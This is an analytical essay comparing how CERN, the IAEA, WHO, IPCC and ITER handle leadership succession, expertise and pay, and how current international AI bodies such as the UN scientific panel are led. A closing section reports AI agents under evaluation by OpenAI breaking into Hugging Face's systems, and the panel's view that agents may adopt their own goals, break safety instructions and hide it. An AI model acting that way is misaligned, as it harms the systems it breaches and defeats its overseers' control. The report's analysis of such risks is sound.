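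The money nearly ran out in 2001, when management told the Council that the machine would cost hundreds of millions of francs more than planned. The Council appointed outside reviewers led by Robert Aymar, a French physicist. CERN cut other research and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. The Council then made Aymar the next Director-General, which put him in charge of fixing the problem he had reviewed.

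By contrast, the United States was building a larger collider in Texas in the same period, the Superconducting Super Collider, with money that Congress voted each year. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion. The annual votes contributed by giving opponents a new chance to end the project every year, but so did the estimated cost, which had more than doubled.

### The IPCC starts again each time

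The IPCC replaces its elected leaders with each assessment, and most of their staff leave too. In *Back to basics for the IPCC*, Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024) draw on their years in the technical support units of the sixth assessment and describe the working groups as "~7-year franchises". When an assessment ends, each unit closes, and the government of an incoming co-chair sets up another, usually in a different country. The units for the fifth assessment were in Bern, Stanford and Potsdam, and those for the sixth in Paris, Bremen and London. Very few staff moved from one set to the next.

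Only the secretariat in Geneva has permanent posts, and its main job is to support the governments' meetings. According to Slade and colleagues, it had little practical knowledge of how the working groups functioned during the sixth assessment. The people who know how to run a chapter team are mostly authors from earlier rounds, and newcomers can learn from them only once the author meetings begin. New co-chairs get no formal training beyond the IPCC's written procedures and guidance. Their predecessors brief them as a favour, often after moving to other jobs.

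As a result, each assessment starts slowly, and different leaders decide the same question differently. In the sixth assessment, some junior researchers did as much work as the lead authors, and the teams disagreed about whether to credit them. Past assessments had set precedents for both choices, and the worst of these disputes helped delay the final synthesis report.

Slade and colleagues accept that some forgetting is useful, because a new team can respond to circumstances without defending old habits. They recommend creating training materials, funding the recording of lessons, and giving elected scientists a say in hiring secretariat staff. They kept the proposals small because anything bigger would need 195 governments to agree.

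Government delegations provide much of the continuity that remains. *A New Assessment Cycle*, a book chapter on how the IPCC prepares its reports, describes governments deciding to begin another round and discussing its direction, sometimes before electing new leaders. Governments that host a support unit also learn a great deal from its staff, but only eight countries had ever hosted one when the chapter was published. A delegate who has attended for fifteen years may know the procedures better than the scientists leading the meeting. This probably gives an advantage to countries that can afford to keep sending the same person.

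### A Chair without a timetable

The seventh assessment began when governments elected Jim Skea in July 2023. They agreed the following January to publish its synthesis report in 2029, but they have not agreed when the three working group reports should appear. According to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* (2026), governments took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetables for earlier assessments. The timetable for this one is still unsettled after almost three and a half years.

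The quarrel is about the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second one ends at a climate summit in November 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four schedules that governments were considering in October 2026:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | All three before the summit? |
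|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before the summit. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. These countries say a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. Kenya's representative to the IPCC has argued that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish work that IPCC authors could assess.

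The complaint about haste has some basis. The IPCC chose authors for the fifth assessment in June 2010, and they finished their three reports 39 to 46 months later. It chose the current authors in August 2025, so option 1 would give them 33 to 37 months. The argument gets stronger with every session that ends without an agreement. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest reviewers and the least published research, as a group want the faster schedule. That makes it harder to believe that concern for poor countries explains all the resistance, particularly from large oil exporters. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but also legitimate concern about inclusion.

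For three years the deadlock did little visible harm, because governments approved the work one year at a time. In October 2025 they passed a budget for 2026, and authors from all three groups met in Paris that December. Yearly approval could not keep working, because the rival schedules diverge during 2027. According to the minutes of an IPCC executive committee meeting in early 2026, the elected scientists discussed the risk that further postponement would delay key decisions until late in the year.

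The meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to fail. Skea suspended it without a timetable or a budget for 2027. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, warned in a post quoted by Carbon Brief that without an approved budget, the secretariat may not spend even the money it already has. Governments resumed the talks online in December. More than 30 African countries had said they would have trouble connecting, and according to a negotiator from Chad, fewer than ten of them managed to take part.

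Early on 4 December the governments agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) cites people following the talks who said the decision covers work only up to that meeting. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Le Figaro that the IPCC's upbeat press release was "misleading".

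Skea's position was never in doubt. The IPCC did lose some institutional memory. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* noted that the IPCC's long-serving Secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, was due to retire in 2026. Annett Möhner had replaced him by November. Earlier, the working group on cutting emissions had lost its American-funded office. But the threat to the programme came from governments, which had to approve the money every year by consensus. A budget for the whole assessment would have removed that threat only if they had passed it in 2023, before positions hardened. In Addis Ababa they could not agree on one.

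### Four deaths in office

A leader's death leaves no time to prepare a handover, so it tests continuity better than a planned retirement does. Four of the five bodies have had a leader die in office.

| Body | Leader and date of death | Acting head | Who chose the acting head | Time until a permanent successor took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Cornelis Bakker, April 1960 | John Adams, who had led the building of its main accelerator | The Council | 15 months |
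| WHO | Lee Jong-wook, May 2006 | Anders Nordström, the official in charge of general management | The Executive Board | Seven and a half months |
| IAEA | Yukiya Amano, July 2019 | Cornel Feruta, the chief coordinator | The Board of Governors | Four and a half months |
| ITER | Bernard Bigot, May 2022 | Eisuke Tada, a deputy Director-General | The Council | Five months |

Bakker died in a plane crash five months after CERN's new accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, first ran. Under the Convention's rule on postponed appointments, the Council could decide how much power the acting head should have. Adams, who filled that role, knew the machine better than anyone, but CERN had too few detectors ready to use it well. In 1961 its physicists dropped a neutrino experiment after finding that their beam would produce too few neutrinos, and a team at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York went on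 to make the discovery they had been after. The shortage of detectors predated the crash, so it is weak evidence that the vacancy slowed CERN down. Still, fifteen months was a long time to wait for a permanent head to set priorities.

Lee died on the morning the World Health Assembly opened in Geneva. Under the Assembly's rules, a senior official takes over at once unless the Executive Board decides otherwise, and the Board confirmed Nordström the next day. The meeting went ahead, and that week governments agreed to start applying parts of the revised International Health Regulations early because of bird flu. The whole treaty took effect in June 2007 as planned. The Board also brought the election forward. Margaret Chan, who had been running the WHO's work on infectious diseases, won that November and took office in January.

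The IAEA Statute has no rule on a vacancy. A week after Amano's death, the Board named Feruta acting chief, as Lokmat Times' *Romanian diplomat becomes acting IAEA chief* (2019) reported. Amano had been ill and, according to RFE/RL, had planned to step down in March 2020, which gave governments some warning and probably shortened the gap.

Feruta then ran for the permanent job while serving as acting head. He lost to Rafael Grossi in the Board by 24 votes to 10, according to the IAEA. In November 2019, with Feruta still in charge, the agency reported uranium particles at an undeclared site in Iran, and he publicly urged Iran to cooperate fully. So an acting head could deliver an unwelcome finding, though the Board had voted the month before and he no longer needed its votes.

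ITER's transition was the smoothest of the four. ITER stressed in its announcement of Bigot's death (2022) that he had spent recent years preparing the senior team. Tada had been a deputy since 2015 and had worked on the project from its earliest days. According to ITER, the Council gave him the post "with full powers, responsibilities and authority". In September, the Council interviewed the finalists and unanimously chose Pietro Barabaschi.

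Construction still went badly. Days before Bigot died, workers had lowered the first large section of the reactor vessel into place, but in 2023 they had to lift it out for repairs. Manufacturers had made the faulty parts years earlier, so the vacancy did not cause the delay.

Rajendra Pachauri resigned as IPCC Chair in February 2015 after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. Ismail El Gizouli of Sudan, a vice-chair, served as acting Chair until October. The fifth assessment was already complete, so there was little work to interrupt.

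All the acting heads came from inside their organisations, and each took over a programme that governments had already approved. None of them had to make a choice as contentious as closing a working accelerator. These cases are therefore good evidence that a deputy can keep an organisation going for some months, but we can learn little from them about how a deputy would handle a crisis. The deadlocked UN may soon provide a harder case.

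### Whether long tenure brings continuity

The IAEA had only two heads, Eklund and Blix, in 36 years, while CERN changed its leader about every five years. Work at both continued steadily, for reasons that had little to do with the person in charge. IAEA inspectors, for example, return to the same plants every year because states have signed safeguards agreements, which stay in force whoever the Director General is.

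The best evidence in favour of long tenure comes from Blix's last years. After the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, Blix spent six years seeking wider powers. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more access. A head with one five-year term might have left halfway through that effort. But Blix had already led the agency for nine years when the war began, and his experience had not revealed the weakness.

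Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had worked in the secretariat since 1984. Grossi had run Amano's office before returning to Argentina's diplomatic service. Appointing someone who knows the organisation preserves institutional memory without keeping the same person in charge. CERN similarly chooses physicists who have worked on its experiments or sat on its committees.

The WHO's smallpox campaign suggests that continuity does not always depend on a long-serving leader. The World Health Assembly approved an intensified campaign in 1966, although Marcolino Candau, who had been Director-General for thirteen years, doubted that it could succeed. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran it for the next decade. When Candau retired in 1973, the campaign kept its mandate from the Assembly, its dedicated budget and Henderson. The last natural case occurred in 1977, under Candau's successor,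 Halfdan Mahler.

ITER was in trouble under its first two Directors-General, who each left within five years. The short tenures may have harmed the project, but they may also have resulted from its troubles, since the Council hastened the second departure.

Several explanations fit CERN's record of continuity equally well. Its medium-term plans let a new leader start with most of the money already allocated. The terms of its Scientific Policy Committee's members overlap with a change of Director-General, so some advisers remember earlier debates. But a half-built accelerator is also hard to abandon, and member states that had paid for a tunnel wanted to use it. The IPCC doesn't have the advantage of an unfinished project, because each assessment ends with a report and governments have to decide whether to pay for another.

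## Getting and keeping expertise

A body can keep its programme when its leader changes and still lose the people who know how to carry it out. Those people may lead the organisation, be on its staff, or work elsewhere and help when asked. The five bodies rely on these three groups in very different proportions.

| Body | At the top | On the staff | On call from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | A physicist | Engineers and technicians who build and run the accelerators | Thousands of visiting scientists who build and use the detectors |
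| IAEA | Usually a lawyer or diplomat | Inspectors and analysts | National laboratories, and experts whom governments lend |
| WHO | A physician until 2017 | Epidemiologists and other health specialists | Expert committees, consultants and about 800 partner institutions |
| IPCC | A climate or energy researcher | Almost nobody | Hundreds of unpaid authors |
| ITER | A scientist or engineer | Engineers who design and assemble the reactor | Members' agencies and their manufacturers |

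CERN is strong in all three columns. The IPCC relies almost entirely on outside experts. The IAEA could not work without its inspectors, though it has mostly managed without a scientist in charge.

### Who the leaders were

The table leaves out acting heads.

| Body | Past heads | Current head |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Thirteen physicists (Bloch, Bakker, Weisskopf, Gregory, Jentschke, Van Hove, Schopper, Rubbia, Llewellyn Smith, Maiani, Aymar, Heuer, Gianotti) and an engineer (Adams) | Thomson, physicist |
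| IAEA | Cole, lawyer and congressman; Eklund, physicist; Blix and ElBaradei, lawyers and diplomats; Amano, diplomat | Grossi, diplomat |
| WHO | Seven physicians (Chisholm, Candau, Mahler, Nakajima, Brundtland, Lee, Chan) | Tedros, biologist with a doctorate in community health |
| IPCC | Bolin, meteorologist; Watson, atmospheric chemist; Pachauri, engineer and economist; Lee, economist | Skea, energy researcher |
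| ITER | Ikeda, engineer turned government official; Motojima, fusion physicist; Bigot, chemist | Barabaschi, engineer |

It is hard to show that the specialists did better. At ITER, Osamu Motojima had run Japan's national fusion institute and knew far more about fusion than Bernard Bigot, yet the 2013 assessors found the leadership weak under Motojima. Bigot's experience of running a large national agency was probably better preparation, but he also had more power than Motojima, so the comparison is not fair.

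The IAEA's record is just as mixed. It missed Iraq's secret programme while Hans Blix, a lawyer, was in charge. But governments had designed its inspections to focus on sites that states declared, and they did so when the director general was Sigvard Eklund, the only physicist to lead the agency. Mohamed ElBaradei, another lawyer, was right about Iraq in 2003 because his staff could check the evidence. At the WHO, Margaret Chan declared the Ebola emergency late, even though she was a physician who had handled SARS in Hong Kong.

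Researchers have not yet tested whether specialists do better as heads of international organisations, but they have sources they could use to do so. Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2025) built a database of the formal powers and personal backgrounds of the heads of 18 international organisations from 1980 to 2020, because nobody had comparable data across organisations. It covers organisations that deal with several issues, so it leaves out a laboratory like CERN. Scholars can also use Radboud University's *IO BIO*, an online dictionary of such leaders that includes Yukiya Amano.

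The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), Amanda Goodall found that leading American hospitals with a physician as chief executive had higher quality scores than those without one, but this may be because good hospitals find it easier to attract doctors as managers.

### A diplomat with a chief scientist, or a scientist in charge

The argument for a diplomat is that much of an inspectorate head's job is negotiation. Grossi negotiates with Tehran and Moscow over whether inspectors may enter a site, and a physicist has no special training for that. A deputy or chief scientist can answer for the evidence. A head who can't rewrite the findings can also tell an angry minister so.

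Tedros, the first head of the WHO who was not a physician, created the post of chief scientist in 2019. Three people had held it by 2025, which suggests that the arrangement is weak. The head appoints the chief scientist and can move them to another job, so the chief scientist can advise but has little protection in a serious disagreement with the head. Stronger protection would require a fixed term and the right to present findings to the governing body without the head's permission.

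The argument for a scientist in charge is strongest when the experts disagree. In 2000 three committees at CERN could not decide whether to keep the LEP collider running, and the director-general, Luciano Maiani, had to weigh the physics himself. A diplomat in his place might have had to count votes or wait. An expert head can also tell when staff are being too reassuring, and specialists may be more willing to work for someone who understands what they do.

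But nobody is an expert in everything a large organisation does, and a scientist may be too attached to one side of an old argument. Herwig Schopper felt able to overrule other accelerator experts on the length of the LEP tunnel, with mixed results.

I think the choice of head should depend on which decisions only the head can make. At CERN these are mostly choices between machines and experiments, so a physicist makes sense. The head of the IAEA decides how to present facts that inspectors have established and has to keep the inspectors' access, so a diplomat suits the job as long as the inspectors are good. CERN once split the job between two Directors-General with different specialties, though neither was a diplomat.

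### Seven years in Vienna

The IAEA Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and most professionals stay for a limited time. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, a new recruit typically gets a three-year contract, and total service "shall normally be seven years". The agency wants member states to benefit from the new skills their nationals bring home, and it wants a steady supply of people with fresh knowledge. Developing countries also like the policy because every departure opens a post that one of their own nationals might win.

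The Director General can make exceptions where specialists are scarce. In the early 2020s, about 30% of professional staff had long-term contracts, most of them in the safeguards department. Others can reapply after a year away.

Critics say the agency still wastes knowledge it paid for. Training an inspector can cost up to €240,000 over five years, and the IAEA's 2025 vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* required recruits to complete six months of training. Much of what inspectors learn afterwards isn't in any manual, such as what a particular plant normally looks like or how to tell when a host is stalling. Some good inspectors leave and never return, or return so late that they need retraining.

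Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, proposed in *Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise* (2010) that recruits could keep the existing system or take an open-ended contract after a year's probation. The agency could end the open-ended contract at any time, with notice and compensation based on length of service. He argued that this would keep good staff and make it easier to dismiss poor ones, whereas the seven-year limit removes both. He expected almost everyone to resist the proposal.

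The limit also affects inspectors' independence. An inspector who must leave after seven years will often need a job at home, perhaps with the national nuclear authority, and so has a reason not to offend their own government.

More recent figures suggest that the seven-year limit is looser than its critics imply. IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025, of whom only 83 were on a final fixed-term contract. Over the previous two years, 249 people had left, or about one in nine each year. If everyone had to leave after seven years, at least one in seven would leave each year. These figures cover the whole agency, so losses could be heavier in a few specialised teams.

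Money and retirements now look like bigger problems. The agency had 199 vacant professional posts, up from 144 two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed recruitment. Within seven years, 277 staff will reach retirement age, including 78 by 2027, 30 of whom work in safeguards. Outsiders warned of a wave of retirements among inspectors in 2005, and the agency got through it, but it had more money to hire replacements then.

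A rich member country can't pay for more inspectors on its own. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2024 review by US government auditors, explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency pays inspectors only from its regular budget, because voluntary contributions might stop. Governments have mostly held that budget flat in real terms since the 1980s. It bought 11% less in October 2022 than in July 2021. The number of inspectors therefore depends on how much all the members agree to pay.

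States can also remove expertise directly. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Axios' *IAEA* (2023) quotes a statement in which Grossi said this removed about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to do it.

### CERN lets people compete to stay

CERN also hires people on fixed-term contracts, but they can apply to stay. A 2026 vacancy notice offers a five-year contract, after which the holder may apply for an indefinite post, subject to conditions. *Administrative Assistant*, a 2025 notice, has the same rule with a two-year contract. Both are office jobs, but the same system covers staff engineers and physicists.

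CERN therefore has several years to judge someone before it commits to employing them for the rest of their career. People who don't get an indefinite post leave with knowledge that CERN paid for, and a few years of uncertainty may put off candidates with families. But CERN can keep the people it most needs. Lyn Evans led the construction of the Large Hadron Collider for 14 years, and a strict seven-year limit would have removed him halfway through, even if he had joined on the day the project started.

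### The WHO loses a quarter of its staff

The WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and was due to have 2,371 fewer by the end of June 2026, according to provisional figures that Devex reported. It still had 8,569 at the end of 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts*. If the two counts cover the same people, almost two thirds of the reduction fell in the first half of 2026. The Independent (Uganda) (2025) put the losses at 808 in the Geneva headquarters and 774 in the Africa office, which serves the region with the most frequent large outbreaks.

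Headcount is a poor measure of lost expertise. When staff leave without being dismissed, who goes depends on who is near retirement or can find another job, so an organisation can easily lose people it would have chosen to keep. Junior and mid-level professionals, who would have become the next senior experts, were among the hardest hit by the WHO's cuts in absolute numbers, according to Health Policy Watch, though there are also a lot of them. The WHO's figures on the cuts leave out consultants, and it engaged more than 8,000 of them in 2024. It may have lost far more people than the official total, or it may be using consultants to do the work of staff who left.

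Some effects are visible at the WHO, which listed limited human resources and high staff turnover among the constraints on its work in 2024 and 2025. Think Global Health reported that in May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, British representatives told the Executive Board they feared the emergencies programme did not have enough resources. Tedros has said that without his approach the WHO would have had to dismiss about 2,900 people instead of 1,282.

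### How the IPCC finds its authors

The IPCC asks governments and observer organisations, such as universities and scientific societies, to nominate experts. Its Bureau, a group of elected scientists, then chooses among them. For the current assessment, the Bureau picked 664 authors and review editors from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees (IPCC, 2025). Before this selection, a smaller group settles the chapter outlines. Many of its members have worked on earlier assessments.

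The IPCC does not pay its authors, so they depend on their employers' goodwill. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, advises nominees to consider whether they have their institution's support before seeking the most demanding roles. Scientists presumably accept the work because it brings standing, contacts and a chance to shape what governments read. The system favours scientists with secure jobs and tolerant employers, both of which are more common in rich countries.

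Governments have some influence over who writes the reports because they nominate scientists. A scientist normally goes through a national "focal point", often a ministry, according to Carbon Brief. A ministry can leave out a scientist whose work it dislikes, and outsiders might not notice. Observer organisations can also nominate scientists, and American scientists used this route in 2025 when their government nominated nobody.

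The Bureau's freedom to choose limits the damage. The Bureau chose about one nominee in six, so a government that put forward weak or obedient candidates could easily have had none of them accepted. This protection is weaker for countries with few nominees, where the Bureau, wanting geographical balance, may be left with whoever the ministry selected.

According to PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations*, the Bureau has to balance each chapter team by range of scientific views, developed and developing countries, newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and gender. In the current assessment, 51% of authors come from developing countries or economies in transition, and 46% are women. Women make up 51.8% of the authors on impacts and adaptation but 41.6% of those on cutting emissions, according to IPCC figures.

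People disagree about whether this balance lowers quality. A team chosen only by citations would have more members from a few rich countries and would probably know less about, say, farming in the Sahel. Relevant peer-reviewed publications are still the most important factor for nominees from developing countries, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's guidance. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a report that their own scientists helped write. The system suits a body that reviews published work over several years, but an inspectorate could not depend on volunteers with other jobs.

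### Other people's laboratories

The IAEA combines its own inspectors with outside specialists. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a nuclear plant with cotton cloths, and a laboratory searches the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal enrichment that a state never declared.

The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyses nearly all samples of nuclear material, but the agency has relied on its members to analyse most environmental samples. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories*, written when inspectors were collecting about 600 environmental samples a year, says that Seibersdorf could analyse at most 20% of them. The rest went to a network that then had 25 laboratories in twelve states and the European Commission. The agency finished rebuilding its laboratories in 2015, so its share may have risen since.

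According to GAO, the network's American members include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, and the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors nuclear tests for the US military. States that distrust the United States may object to these laboratories analysing their samples. To address this, the IAEA removes the country's name from each sample and sends parts of it to laboratories in different states, so that a false result would stand out. The comparison between laboratories is the better protection, because an analyst who found uranium enriched to 60% might well guess where it came from.

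The network saves the IAEA from buying every costly instrument and recruiting everyone who can use it, but it also leaves the agency dependent on a few members. In 2022 the United States was working on 105 of the 410 support tasks the agency had asked members to take on, and China on three. Member governments also paid for 35 experts inside the safeguards programme. The United States could hurt the agency by withdrawing its help, without falsifying anything.

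### The pay problem

The IAEA already competes with nuclear companies for specialists. A body that needed people who understand frontier AI would face much richer competitors. Fortune (2026) estimates that fewer than 1,000 scientists can build the most advanced language models.

| Job | Period | Amount a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC author | 2026 | Nothing | |
| WHO senior professional (grade P5) | 2025 | Up to $165,000 | Published salary |
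| WHO senior director (grade D2) | 2025 | Up to $205,942 | Published salary |
| OpenAI research scientist | 2026 | $245,000 to $685,000 | Base salary |
| Fourteen Anthropic technical staff | 2025 | $300,000 to $690,000 | Base salary |
| WHO senior professional (grade P5) | 2026–27 | About $360,000 | Full cost to the WHO in Geneva |
| WHO senior director (grade D2) | 2026–27 | About $450,000 | Full cost to the WHO in Geneva |
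| Average Anthropic employee | Third quarter of 2026 | About $1.28 million | Full pay cost, at an annual rate |
| Average OpenAI employee | 2025 | $1.5 million | Shares only |

The WHO figures come from Health Policy Watch. The IAEA uses the same UN grades, while CERN and ITER set their own scales. The companies' base salaries come from federal filings described in Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* and PYMNTS's *AI Startups*. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's share awards. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) takes the Anthropic average of $106,920 a month from the company's prospectus.

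The lowest-paid research scientist in OpenAI's filings earns more in base salary than the WHO's published maximum for a senior director. But comparing published WHO salaries with total company pay exaggerates the gap, because allowances, pension contributions and a Geneva cost-of-living supplement make up a large part of what a WHO post costs, and UN staff usually pay no national income tax. Measured by cost to the employer, the average Anthropic employee costs about three and a half times as much as a senior WHO professional. The Anthropic average includes staff who do no research, so the gap for a leading researcher is much larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Meta offered signing bonuses as high as $100 million, although he was describing a rival.

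CERN faces a milder version of this problem. Every five years, it compares its basic salaries with those in its main recruitment market. The results guide the Director-General's proposals, and the Council may take the budget into account when it decides. A body that recruited AI researchers would have to include OpenAI and Anthropic in an honest comparison, and finance ministries seem unlikely to accept salaries at that level.

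CERN also has a recruiting advantage that higher pay elsewhere can't easily match, because physicists who want to work on the world's largest collider have to work there. In AI, companies own the most powerful systems, so a researcher who left for a public body would usually give up access to the best equipment as well as higher pay.

Some researchers will accept lower pay, especially those who are already wealthy. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, many of their staff could become rich enough not to need a high salary. But their wealth would be largely in shares of the companies they might have to inspect, so a public employer would have to make them sell the shares or keep them off those inspections.

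## How international AI bodies are led today

None of the AI bodies that governments have created so far carries out inspections, so none has to outbid OpenAI for inspectors. The four most prominent are a scientific panel at the UN, a report that the British government commissioned, a network of national testing institutes, and an organisation that China launched in July 2026.

| Body | Leader | Who picks the leader | Length of term | What the leader can decide |
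|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Two co-chairs | The panel's 40 members | Not set, but members serve three years | Little on paper, since the panel publishes as a group |
| International AI Safety Report | A Chair | The British government | Not set | The final text, with the writing team |
| Network of AI institutes | A coordinating country | The member institutes' governments | Not set | The agenda of meetings |
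| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chairperson of its Council | The Council | Not yet known | Not yet defined |

Nobody in the second column can demand a copy of a model, enter a company's offices or stop a release. They are scientific chairs, meeting chairs or coordinators, with few or no staff of their own. The first full-time executive head of an intergovernmental AI body will probably be whoever runs the secretariat of the Chinese organisation, which has no mandate to inspect developers either.

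### How the UN panel got its members

Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to an advisory body on AI that António Guterres had set up. It spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions and concluded that they needed a common factual basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, then created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. These are its main rules:

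- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call, considers governments' nominations alongside other candidates, and recommends a list of 40 for the Assembly to appoint.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot join.
- Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep disclosing them.
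- The panel publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary.
- Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

More than 2,600 people were candidates, and about one in 65 got a place. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three parts of the UN system reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

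The Assembly voted on 40 names for 40 seats, much as the WHO's members used to receive a single name from the Executive Board. Ukraine objected to one of the 40, the Russian AI regulation specialist Andrei Neznamov, and abstained on the whole list.

### The vote and the American objections

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. The other 72 members of the Assembly recorded no vote, so about 61% of the UN's members supported the panel. The list would have fallen 12 votes short under CERN's rule, which requires two thirds of all members.

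Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection had not been transparent.

The first complaint doesn't fit the resolution very well, because the panel can't prescribe policy and so no government cedes authority to it. But the IPCC has no power over governments either, and its findings have shaped climate negotiations for decades. An administration that expects the AI panel to have similar influence has a reason to object at the start.

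The complaint about authoritarian influence is hard to assess from the membership alone. China has two members, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the cloud-computing expert Wang Jian. The United States also has two, the academics Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Under the nationality cap, neither of the two leading AI powers could have had more.

Lovelace had a stronger argument about transparency. The resolution required a published call with criteria, but it did not require anyone to explain why 40 people were chosen and more than 2,500 were not.

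### What the co-chairs can do

The panel's members elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, as in the IPCC's working groups. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist rather than a scientist, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

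The resolution gives the co-chairs one specific duty, to answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. It sets no length for their terms, no majority for electing them and no procedure for removing them. Members' terms end on 11 February 2029, so Bengio and Ressa could presumably stay until then. The co-chairs cannot hire or dismiss the staff who support them, but they have influence over drafting, and reporters want to hear from them.

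The Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the panel. The review falls in the session that opens in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms are due to end. This is a version of the reappointment problem that affects the whole panel at once. The threat looks modest for now, since closing the panel would require support from an Assembly in which only two states voted against its members.

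### A first report in four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report was due before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution also created this annual meeting, where the panel must present its findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven subjects, from AI science and economics to human rights and child safety. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned that the forces driving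 AI forward were not the ones that would deliver its benefits. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

By comparison, the IPCC's current authors will need more than two and a half years to finish their first main report.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident, its first on a single topic.

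The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that three conditions together could produce it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident, which occurred in a real system rather than a laboratory.

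The panel offered two explanations for what had gone wrong. The default was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. Although it is a "non-prescriptive" body, it came close to giving advice when it suggested that AI safety may now involve collective security as well as how companies govern themselves.

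Nobody outside the panel had to approve its brief. Governments deleted passages from the IPCC's summary in Berlin in 2014, but they had no chance to do so with the brief, and the UN could not review the findings either. The panel released an unedited version while world leaders were in New York, so it reached them when they were most likely to read it.

The panel also had no right to investigate. IAEA staff could visit factories in Iraq in 2003, but the UN panel's job is to synthesise existing research. It can't require OpenAI to hand over logs or make its engineers available for interviews, so it had to depend on what the companies and other researchers chose to share. It could criticise how OpenAI tests its agents but couldn't order a change.

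It is also unclear who decides when panel members disagree. The resolution sets no voting rule for reports or briefs and provides no way to record dissent. Someone who thinks the episode was mostly a security lapse can't tell from the rules whether Bengio's emphasis needed the support of 21 members or all 40.

### Governments at arm's length

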